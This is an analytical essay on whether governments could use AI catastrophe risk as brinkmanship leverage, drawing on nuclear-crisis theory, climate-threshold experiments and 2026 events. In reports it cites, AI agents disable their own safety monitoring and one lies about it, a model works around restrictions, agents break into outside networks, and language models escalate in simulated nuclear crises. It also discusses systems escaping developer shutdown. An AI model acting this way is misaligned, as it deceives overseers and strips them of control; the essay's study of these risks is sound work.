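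In an article on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, the political scientists Pauly and McDermott illustrate the problem with Schelling's climbers. They compare a state that hopes to win through nuclear superiority to a climber who plans to cut the rope and then push the other off the cliff. The knife may be too blunt, or the other climber may see it and push first. A state that seeks a decisive advantage in AI has a similar plan.

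An AI race resembles a firestorm crisis only loosely, because a firestorm crisis can turn nuclear at any moment, while an AI race may last for years and give rivals more time to exchange messages. Bell and Macdonald also count a reason to strike first only if leaders are aware of it. If leaders expected rivals to match any AI breakthrough within a few months, they would have less reason to be first, and the race would be closer to brinkmanship. The type of crisis therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about a technology that does not yet exist.

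### How leaders supply the element of chance

In Schelling's theory, chance makes a threat credible because the leader no longer controls the final decision. Pauly and McDermott object that an accident can't start a nuclear war by itself. Even if a weapon went off by mistake, somebody would still have to order the first deliberate launch. They therefore compare the brink to a cliff with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured, and can still choose whether to climb back up.

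Real leaders may be frightened, humiliated or angry, so nobody can be sure what they will choose. A perfectly rational leader would always back away from the brink, and the rival would have nothing to fear. Pauly and McDermott describe three sources of chance, but the AI examples in the table are not theirs.

| Source of chance | In a nuclear crisis | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | A mechanical failure or stray aircraft forces a leader to decide how to respond | An AI agent damages a foreign network, and its government must decide whether this was an attack |
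| Self-control | A leader panics, seeks revenge or acts on a false alarm | A leader rushes out an untested system after a false report that the rival is about to win |
| Control of others | A subordinate fires without permission, or the enemy escalates a limited war | A company or an AI system takes a step that no government approved |

Leaders may also misjudge how much control anyone has. Pauly and McDermott cite evidence that people at the top of an organisation overestimate their control over events. Leaders also tend to think an opponent is more united than it is, while assuming that the opponent can see the divisions on the leaders' own side. Chinese officials might therefore mistake an American company's reckless release for government policy, while American officials assumed that their Chinese counterparts knew it was not.

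Diplomats have sometimes used their leaders' emotions as a warning. During the 1973 Middle East war, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would not accept Soviet troops there. Dobrynin answered that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". Such a warning has force because the listener, like Kissinger, cannot know how far to believe it.

Pauly and McDermott support their theory with historical examples and psychological research, but they do not measure how often emotion led to a concession. They also caution that the theory may not apply outside nuclear crises.

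### Governments and the companies that take the risks

The missiles, ships and aircraft in the Cuban crisis belonged to governments. Companies train and release most frontier AI models, so a government that wants to threaten a rival with AI risk, or offer to reduce that risk, needs their cooperation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had already spent billions of dollars on AI, but did little of that work expecting models as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos and others like it.

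A dispute in 2026 tested the US government's authority over one of these companies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wanted to limit the use of its models in mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that operate without human control, and that the Trump administration responded by barring the company from government systems. Soon after, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had similar limits, but it relied on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them.

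The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

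The government could punish Anthropic and find another supplier, but this did not give the Pentagon an unrestricted version of Anthropic's models. The government's own argument in court also implied that a private company could affect how a military system behaved. The government had far less authority over Anthropic than Kennedy had over the navy.

The dispute, however, was about how the military could use finished models, not how fast companies could develop new ones. The government has other powers that affect development and release more directly. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Members of Congress have proposed going further. One bill would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders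 has proposed halting AI development altogether.

Suppose a president offered to suspend frontier training at American laboratories for six months if China lifted an export ban. The president would need the companies' consent or a legal power to stop them, and a company that objected could go to court. China might lift the ban and then see a judge allow the training to continue. OpenAI can halt its research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision, but the company, not the president, makes that decision.

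The threat has the same weakness, because if a president ordered companies to drop their safeguards, some might refuse, as Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions.

A president could instead tell a rival that reckless companies might cause a disaster whatever the government did. This would be believable, and it would supply the element of chance that Schelling's method needs. But the rival would then wonder how the president could restrain those companies after the rival gave in. General LeMay's wish to attack Cuba raised a similar doubt in 1962, but Kennedy was his commander-in-chief and could order him not to.

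Governments could gain more control over AI companies through new laws, contracts or public ownership. They might well do so if the danger grew large enough to use as a threat, because it would also frighten their own citizens. Their limited control is therefore a weaker objection to AI brinkmanship in the long run than it is today.

### AI systems as a party outside the bargain

Even a government that fully controlled its companies might not control their AI. Two leaders can settle a dispute because each has something to gain. An AI system pursuing some other goal would have no reason to stop when they agreed.

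OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI acted outside its limits. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the companies' software unexpectedly broke into other corporations' networks during routine internal tests. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

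Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Biddle compares the break-ins to a test of a guided missile that veers off course, and is sceptical of people who see them as a sign that computers will develop bad intentions. For brinkmanship, whether someone can stop a misbehaving system matters more than why it misbehaves. The companies could still halt the work and change their rules, so the break-ins resemble the unauthorised attack on the U-2, which broke the chain of command but did not prevent the leaders from ending the crisis.

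But a foreign government might not see such an incident as an accident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia is an American ally, and a rival that found an American agent in its systems during a crisis would have more reason to suspect an attack, especially if Washington had just threatened to loosen its control over AI.

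The 1962 crisis also had a party outside the bargain, Fidel Castro. He urged a nuclear strike against the United States, but Khrushchev was able to settle with Kennedy without him because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. If an AI system were running on computers that its developer could not reach, neither government would have anyone who could carry out a settlement.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

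Leaders might also hand crisis decisions to AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models would behave as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent saw the action but did not know it was unintended.

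All the games involved nuclear signalling, such as alerts. The table gives the share of games in which each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne's main text attributes both cases to simulated accidents, although some footnotes describe them as choices. Before the accidents, GPT-5.2 had selected a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. It had described that campaign as "strictly limited" to military targets, but the accident turned it into an attack without limits.

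Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched an expanded nuclear campaign near the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had expected a conventional attack because of that earlier restraint. In Powell's auction, states learn how resolute a rival is by watching how long it stays in, but here Gemini drew the wrong conclusion from watching its rival. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

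Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. This is the most awkward result for brinkmanship. The mildest action the models took was to return to their starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. A government that used AI risk to pressure a rival would gain nothing if the rival had left its decisions to a system that behaved like this.

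These results may not carry over to a real crisis. The models were playing characters in a game, with no lives at stake, and they are older than the best models now available. The tournament also had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

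### A false report about a Chinese ship

Biddle argues that an incident in the spring of 2026 could have led to human extinction. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military then made plans to intercept the ship.

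Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how CNN's sources said this happened:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting, and circulated it.
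4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the error and stopped.

The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* gives much the same account, but says an analyst discovered that AI had produced the report. Both articles rely on CNN, which spoke to four anonymous sources and received no comment from the Pentagon. Three senators later asked for an investigation, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that they based their request on public reports and released nothing that independently established what had happened.

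One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Nobody can know whether China would have responded to a boarding with force, and even a clash at sea would have been several steps from nuclear war. People made every decision, including the one to stop, so we can learn little from the case about what AI would do in command. But the case suggests that AI can weaken leaders' control while leaving them formally in charge, by giving them false information in a form they trust.

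This danger also gave the United States no leverage. Nobody had created it on purpose or attached a demand to it. If Washington had demanded the nuclear components, China could not have handed them over, because the ship was not carrying any.

Similar errors may become more common. According to The Jerusalem Post, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy in January to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different orders and safety standards.

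### Whether unpredictable AI would help a brinkman

One could argue that unpredictable AI is what Schelling's method requires. Pauly and McDermott objected to Schelling that someone must still choose nuclear war after an accident. A loss of control over AI would require no such choice, because the system could cause a catastrophe while every leader was trying to prevent it, just as Schelling's climber could slip while trying to stay on the cliff. Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, published in 2025, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control.

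President Nixon's attempts to seem unpredictable show a problem with this argument. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything to end the war. Nguyen Co Thach, a North Vietnamese diplomat, later said his side had seen through this. American troops were gradually withdrawing, so Nixon's "stick" was getting smaller. AI could avoid that problem because its unpredictability would be real.

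But a threat from someone who really is out of control has a different flaw. Pauly and McDermott describe research suggesting that such threats fail because the target expects to suffer whether or not it gives way. Likewise, a rival terrified of an AI system that nobody could stop would have no reason to make a concession.

For AI to work like the die in Schelling's chess game, its behaviour would have to be unpredictable while it was running, but its developer would have to be able to shut it down reliably. These requirements are hard to meet together. In most of the cases that Anthropic disclosed, Claude was dangerous because it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A developer could still meet both if it could stop the system without the system's cooperation, for example by refusing to run the model on computers it controls. That would fail if the system had already escaped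 to other machines, which the developer might not know.

The rival would also need to recognise that the danger was a matter of chance. In Payne's simulation, an accident looked to the other side like a deliberate attack. A government that put an unpredictable system in charge of its forces could therefore provoke retaliation instead of the concession it had hoped for.

The United States and China have rejected the most extreme version of this idea. In 2024, both affirmed the importance of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. That commitment does not cover decisions to train or deploy AI, where a government could still try to gain from having less control.

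## Danger that builds slowly and has no known threshold

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, and the whole world knew about it from the seventh, when Kennedy gave his speech. Dixit and colleagues recount that on the second Saturday the treasury secretary told Kennedy's other advisers, "We haven't got but one more day". AI risk may instead build over years, and nobody knows at what point people would lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects international security to become more dangerous over the next 15 years for structural reasons, including military AI, whatever policy any one government follows. With a danger like that, there is no particular day on which a government must give way.

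In the simplest model of brinkmanship, a slow danger can create as much pressure as a fast one.

### Why speed drops out of the simplest model

According to Powell's summary, Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) showed that the risk states run in a crisis does not depend on how fast the danger rises. Let p(t) be the chance that disaster has struck by time t. Each state decides how long to stay in the crisis, but since the risk only goes up, choosing a time t is the same as choosing a total risk, r = p(t). The rest of the calculation depends only on the risks the two states choose and their payoffs from winning, submitting and disaster. If the danger rises at a tenth of the speed, each state stays ten times as long and runs the same total risk.

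Powell's state would run a risk of about 1.5%. It quits after three days if the danger grows by half a percentage point a day, and after three years if the danger grows by half a point a year. Either way, it has run the same risk and had the same chance that its rival would quit first.

The danger has to keep rising until one side quits. Suppose racing adds 1% to the risk of catastrophe and then no more, and both states would accept 1.5%. Neither has a reason to give way, and in Powell's model the situation on the ground then determines the outcome. In Cuba, that would have left the missiles where they were. Kennedy's speech had set no firm deadline, and he worried from the start that the Soviet Union would wait. By the Thursday, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, was warning that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". An AI threat that levelled off would likewise favour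 whichever side was content with the status quo, such as a rival that already had an export ban in place and could keep it.

### What changes when the danger takes years

Neither Powell nor Dixit and colleagues let the players discount the future, which means caring less about a loss because it comes later. Discounting hardly matters in a crisis that lasts thirteen days, but over years it can remove the pressure to back down altogether.

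Suppose a government regards a loss next year as 5% less serious than the same loss today, and is certain that its rival will never back down. With the invented payoffs used earlier, conceding costs 10 and disaster costs 190. Let h be the chance of disaster during the coming year. Conceding now costs 10. Waiting a year and then conceding costs

0.95 × (10(1 − h) + 190h) = 0.95 × (10 + 180h).

The government does better to wait if the annual risk, h, is below about 0.3%. The calculation gives the same result the next year, so the government can put off its concession indefinitely. If it did not discount the future, it would do better to concede at once, however small the risk.

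Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is roughly 1% a year. But that estimate covers the risk from all developers, and a threat to race involves only the risk that the threatener would add. If that were a tenth of the total, the added risk would be 0.1% a year, and this government would wait. The result depends heavily on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. If they put the loss at 10,000 instead of 190, a yearly risk of about 0.005% would be enough to make conceding at once the better choice.

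Leaders may also leave office before a slowly building danger causes a disaster. Khrushchev was still in power during the Cuban missile crisis, and his handling of it was one of the main charges against him when the Presidium dismissed him two years later. A leader who makes a concession to reduce AI risk suffers the loss immediately, while most of the benefit may go to a successor. If such a leader cared only half as much about a disaster that came after they left office, their resolve would rise from 10% to 19%. The threatener's leader may reason in the same way, and two bolder governments would probably create more total risk than they would have in a two-week crisis. The threatened government can also wait for an election to replace the leader who made the threat.

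Powell's assumptions of fixed payoffs and a fixed tempo are also difficult to defend over several years. A state that wanted chips badly enough to threaten a catastrophe would meanwhile be building its own chip factories, so the rival's concession would be worth less each year. On tempo, Powell notes that a state that expected to win at a given level of conflict would want to lower the risk of losing control. A state that was ahead in AI would likewise rather keep its lead and make its own work safer than frighten a rival it already expected to beat.

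Finally, both states in the model know the curve p(t). With AI they would have to guess at it, and their guesses would change over time. Suppose a government thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, an average of 5.5%. If ten years pass without a disaster, it should lower its average to about 3.5%, since a quiet decade is much more likely if the risk is low. A threat based on that danger would weaken with every year that passed without a disaster. Ten quiet years with weak systems are little evidence of how safe strong ones would be, but a government that didn't want to concede could easily overlook that.

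### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

The best evidence on how people respond to a threshold they can't locate comes from experiments about climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in 40 groups of ten. They didn't tell the students that the game was related to the climate.

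Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common fund, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1. Every chip in the fund paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost each member about €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips themselves, but neither was binding.

Ten groups played each of the four versions of the game. In some versions the number of chips needed, the size of the loss, or both were uncertain, and the computer drew the uncertain values at random after everyone had contributed.

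| Chips the group needed | Loss to each player if it fell short | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 15.5 | 8.0 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold lay. These players pledged slightly more than the others but contributed about half as much. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of escaping the catastrophe. The other four had chances of between 7% and 20%, and they also failed. Two groups that knew the threshold failed too, and in each of them one player had contributed far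 less than promised.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students played the game with five different ranges for the threshold, again with ten groups of ten for each. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of ten chips, and the group was otherwise going to buy enough to be safe, the missing chip adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15. That is an average loss of €1.50, which is more than the gain. With a range of 20 chips, the average loss falls to €0.75, so the player gains by holding back. Players are therefore predicted to hold back once the range exceeds 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

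| Chips the group needed | Average cost to a player of holding back one chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered it. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012 so closely that the two papers may be reporting the same groups. If so, the papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

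These students played for real only once and could not learn more about the threshold during the game. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a longer game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of the threshold, the group's members lost 90% of the money they had left. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 at first knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After the fifth round, 20 of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

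| What players knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 61% |

The vague warning didn't help. The precise one made people contribute significantly more in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups of each kind, the improvement from 42% to 61% could have been chance (p = 0.162).

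### What the experiments suggest for AI

The students behaved rather like Schelling's chess players, who avoided disaster when it was certain but took risks when it depended on the roll of a die.

With AI, people are unsure both how bad a catastrophe would be and how close it is, and the experiments suggest that uncertainty about how close it is does more damage to cooperation. A government deciding whether to give in to an AI threat faces much the same choice as a player deciding whether to contribute an expensive chip. The concession is a definite loss, and it only slightly reduces the chance of crossing a threshold that might be far away. For the same reason, the government making the threat sees little risk in its own next step towards danger. If both governments reasoned like this, they would drift into danger without either gaining a concession. Players in the experiments also contributed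 less than they pledged, which suggests that governments may not keep voluntary promises to develop AI carefully.

But the students were paying into a common fund. Nobody was threatening anyone, and they could not make demands or offer to reduce the danger in return for a payment. A player who gave less than the others gained no power over them, whereas a state that holds back in AI may fear that rivals who don't will gain power over it. Free riding is also easier in a group of ten than between two rivals, who can each see that their own choice matters a great deal.

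The stakes in the experiments were also small. The theory behind them implies that if the catastrophe had cost each player €150, the dividing line would have been a range of about 158 chips, and cooperation should have been possible in every version of the game. Relative to what a government would give up by holding back, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than losing €15 is relative to the price of a chip. So a government that fully believed in the danger might hold back even without knowing the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test larger losses, and they advise against relying on fear. They recommend penalties that work whatever people believe about the threshold, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

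### If the dangerous phase is very short

The danger from AI may not always build slowly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was chiefly worried about recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) defines as a hypothetical AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically. Each improvement would speed up the next, so a danger that had grown for years might peak within weeks.

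Nalebuff's result applies here only if states can quit sooner when the danger grows faster, and quitting takes time. Suppose two governments need a week to agree on a concession, and neither will run a risk above 1.5%. If the danger grows by a tenth of a percentage point a week, they have fifteen weeks. If it grows by ten points a week, the risk will reach 10% by the time they can agree. The threatener can then threaten only a large risk, not a small one, which brings back the credibility problem.

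Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so leaders could have, or believe they have, very little time before a point of no return. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to attack first. Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Even a hotline might be too slow. Governments set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and Brundage saw no public evidence of similar preparations for AI.

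Any bargaining would therefore have to happen before the dangerous phase, over whether to enter it. This would be easier if governments could tell when they were about to enter that phase.

### Whether a long wait or a fast race is more dangerous

In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous. In this "pre-AGI zone", states don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. They assume the worst and arm against it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1962, through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster move to AGI would shorten the pre-AGI period. Kreps also hopes that AGI could simulate crises and warn leaders how others might interpret their actions.

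Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because competitors cut corners to stay ahead. AI companies used to hold models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that it might relax its safeguards if others did. One company's racing could therefore spread to the others without anyone making a threat.

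Kreps worries about war through misunderstanding, while Brundage worries mostly about accidents and misuse. A long wait gives misunderstandings more time to happen, but haste makes each year more dangerous. A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to 9.6% over ten years, about the same as a 5% yearly risk over two years (9.8%). Hurrying is safer only if the yearly risk grows by a smaller factor than the time shrinks, and nobody has measured either for AI.

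Kreps's argument also assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published test results and signs of how much computing they use. She accepts that a state may gain by hiding its progress while others reveal theirs. The volume's editors think much depends on whether competition makes such openness less likely. It probably does, since companies and governments in a close race have more to lose by revealing their methods. The Cold War comparison is also weaker than it looks. Relations grew steadier after 1962 because the two governments had learned each other's limits from a series of frightening crises, not from building weapons faster.

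Neither pace would suit a government that wanted to use AI risk as leverage. In Kreps's long uncertain period, rivals could easily misjudge each other's resolve and start a crisis, but the danger might grow too slowly to force a decision. In Brundage's fast race, the danger would be urgent enough, but governments would have little time to negotiate. Brinkmanship would work best at a pace between these, if the danger rose noticeably over weeks or months and both governments knew it.

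### Whether an accident could create a recognised crisis

A serious accident might give AI risk the definite moment of crisis that it lacks. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) reports Coxon's optimism that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have a similar effect, making laboratories more willing to pace development together.

The greatest alarm of 2026 began when Coxon resigned in September, not with the attack. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's announcement within days, compared with 6.1 million views for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. People more senior than Coxon had given much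 the same warning at least four times since 2023.

Lichtenberg suggests that this alarm spread because the public was already angry about data centres. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the extent of public alarm is poor evidence of how great the danger is. Many Americans already believed in the danger. The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025, almost a year earlier, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

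Politicians reacted quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". On September 29 the White House published an accord signed by six AI companies, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The United States and China also began a dialogue on AI (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

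None of this required anyone to slow down. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* (2026) reports that President Trump argued companies could police themselves without slowing development. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had described the companies as moving at full speed even as they asked for regulation or a global pause.

The alarm of 2026 shows that people can come to see AI as an emergency within days. But the pressure on leaders came from their own citizens, and no government is known to have used the alarm to demand anything from a rival. The alarm might even have made it harder for the United States to make such demands. If American voters become more frightened of AI than the Chinese leadership is, American resolve falls and the United States becomes easier to threaten than China.

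An accident that killed many people would presumably cause more alarm than a resignation. It would still resemble the vague warning in the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, since it would prove that AI could be dangerous without showing how near the threshold was. Once the developer had shut the system down, the immediate danger would be over, so the rival could not end it by conceding. In the Cuban missile crisis, the danger continued from day to day because the missiles were still in place.

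A threatener could also create a crisis by setting a date. On October 27 Robert Kennedy asked for an answer within 12 to 24 hours, a deadline his brother's speech had not set. Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw before the message reached him, so it isn't clear that the deadline achieved anything. In AI, a government could name the day on which its laboratories would drop a safeguard unless its rival lifted an export ban. The rival would then have to decide by that day, even though nobody could tell it how much dropping the safeguard would increase the danger.

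## Many competitors and no clear way to signal

A rival can learn from a deadline when it has to decide, but it also needs to know who is making the threat, what would satisfy them, and what will happen if it gives way or refuses. In 1962 two leaders managed, with some difficulty, to tell each other all this. Frontier AI has more competitors, and the communication channels between them are new.

### How Washington and Moscow exchanged messages

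Kennedy's television speech made clear who was making the demand and what he wanted, but it was a poor place to offer Khrushchev anything in return. The two leaders used letters and private meetings to bargain over what Khrushchev would get.

In his written reply on October 27, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba but did not mention removing US missiles from Turkey. He wanted to hide that concession from voters and allies, so his brother made it in a private meeting with the Soviet ambassador.

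Another private channel was less reliable. On October 26 Aleksandr Feklisov, the chief Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, had lunch with John Scali, an ABC News reporter. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a settlement, and Kennedy's advisers took it for a message from Khrushchev. Feklisov said that Scali had proposed it. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali later found no evidence in Soviet records that Moscow had authorised an offer.

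In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying there. A fast link can prevent misunderstandings about such moves, but it can't make a threat or a promise believable.

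With AI, it may not even be clear who is making a threat. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go. A government that thinks this way could mistake one company's haste for a threat from Washington. It could also dismiss a real threat from Washington if it knew how little control the US government had over the companies.

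### How numbers dilute a threat

Even a clear threat may be less effective when many developers add to the same danger. Suppose each competitor adds an independent 2% chance of catastrophe a year. The chance that n competitors all get through the year safely is 0.98ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The first two rows of the table use this formula. In the last two, one leader adds 10% and seven others add 0.5% each. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these risks.

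| Competitors | Who stops | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally dangerous | Either one | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
| Eight, equally dangerous | Any one | 14.9% | 13.2% | 1.7 points |
| One leader and seven others | The leader | 13.1% | 3.4% | 9.7 points |
| One leader and seven others | One of the others | 13.1% | 12.7% | 0.4 points |

A concession that makes one competitor stop reduces the danger by nearly as much when there are eight equal competitors as when there are two. If a rival put the loss from catastrophe at 190, as in the earlier examples, removing one competitor's risk would be worth about 3.7 to it with two competitors and 3.3 with eight. A government may still be discouraged from conceding when there are eight, because most of the danger would remain, whereas with two the concession would halve it.

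Having many competitors weakens a threat mostly by changing how the others respond. When one of eight competitors makes a threat, the other seven all benefit if it stops, whoever makes the concession. Each can therefore wait for another to concede, as the students in the climate experiments could leave others to buy the expensive chips. A government that does concede may then face the same demand from someone else. And if one developer stops, the rest may hire its staff, buy its computer chips and move faster, which would cancel part of the reduction in risk.

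A threatener could in principle gain from having many rivals. If each of seven competitors values its stopping at 3.3, together they value it at about 23. But to get concessions worth that much, the threatener would need the seven to agree on what each should give up.

The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that all eight developers used the same training method, and that there was a 2% chance that the method would fail and cause a catastrophe whoever used it. The total risk would be 2%, and it would still be 2% if one developer stopped.

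Competitors are unlikely to contribute equally to the danger, because the most capable systems are probably also the most dangerous. If the leader creates most of the danger, its threat is stronger than one from either of two equal competitors, and the other competitors have almost no leverage. But the leader also has the most to lose by stopping. If its competitors are only months behind, one of them may soon build a system as dangerous as the one the leader gave up.

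### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

International relations scholars call an action a "costly signal" if its cost makes it believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how such signals could make an American promise of restraint in AI believable. They distinguish four kinds by when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions.

| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Effect of later behaviour | As a signal of resolve | As a signal of restraint in AI |
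|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The state pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly demanding that a rival withdraw | Publicly promising to respect other states' sovereignty |
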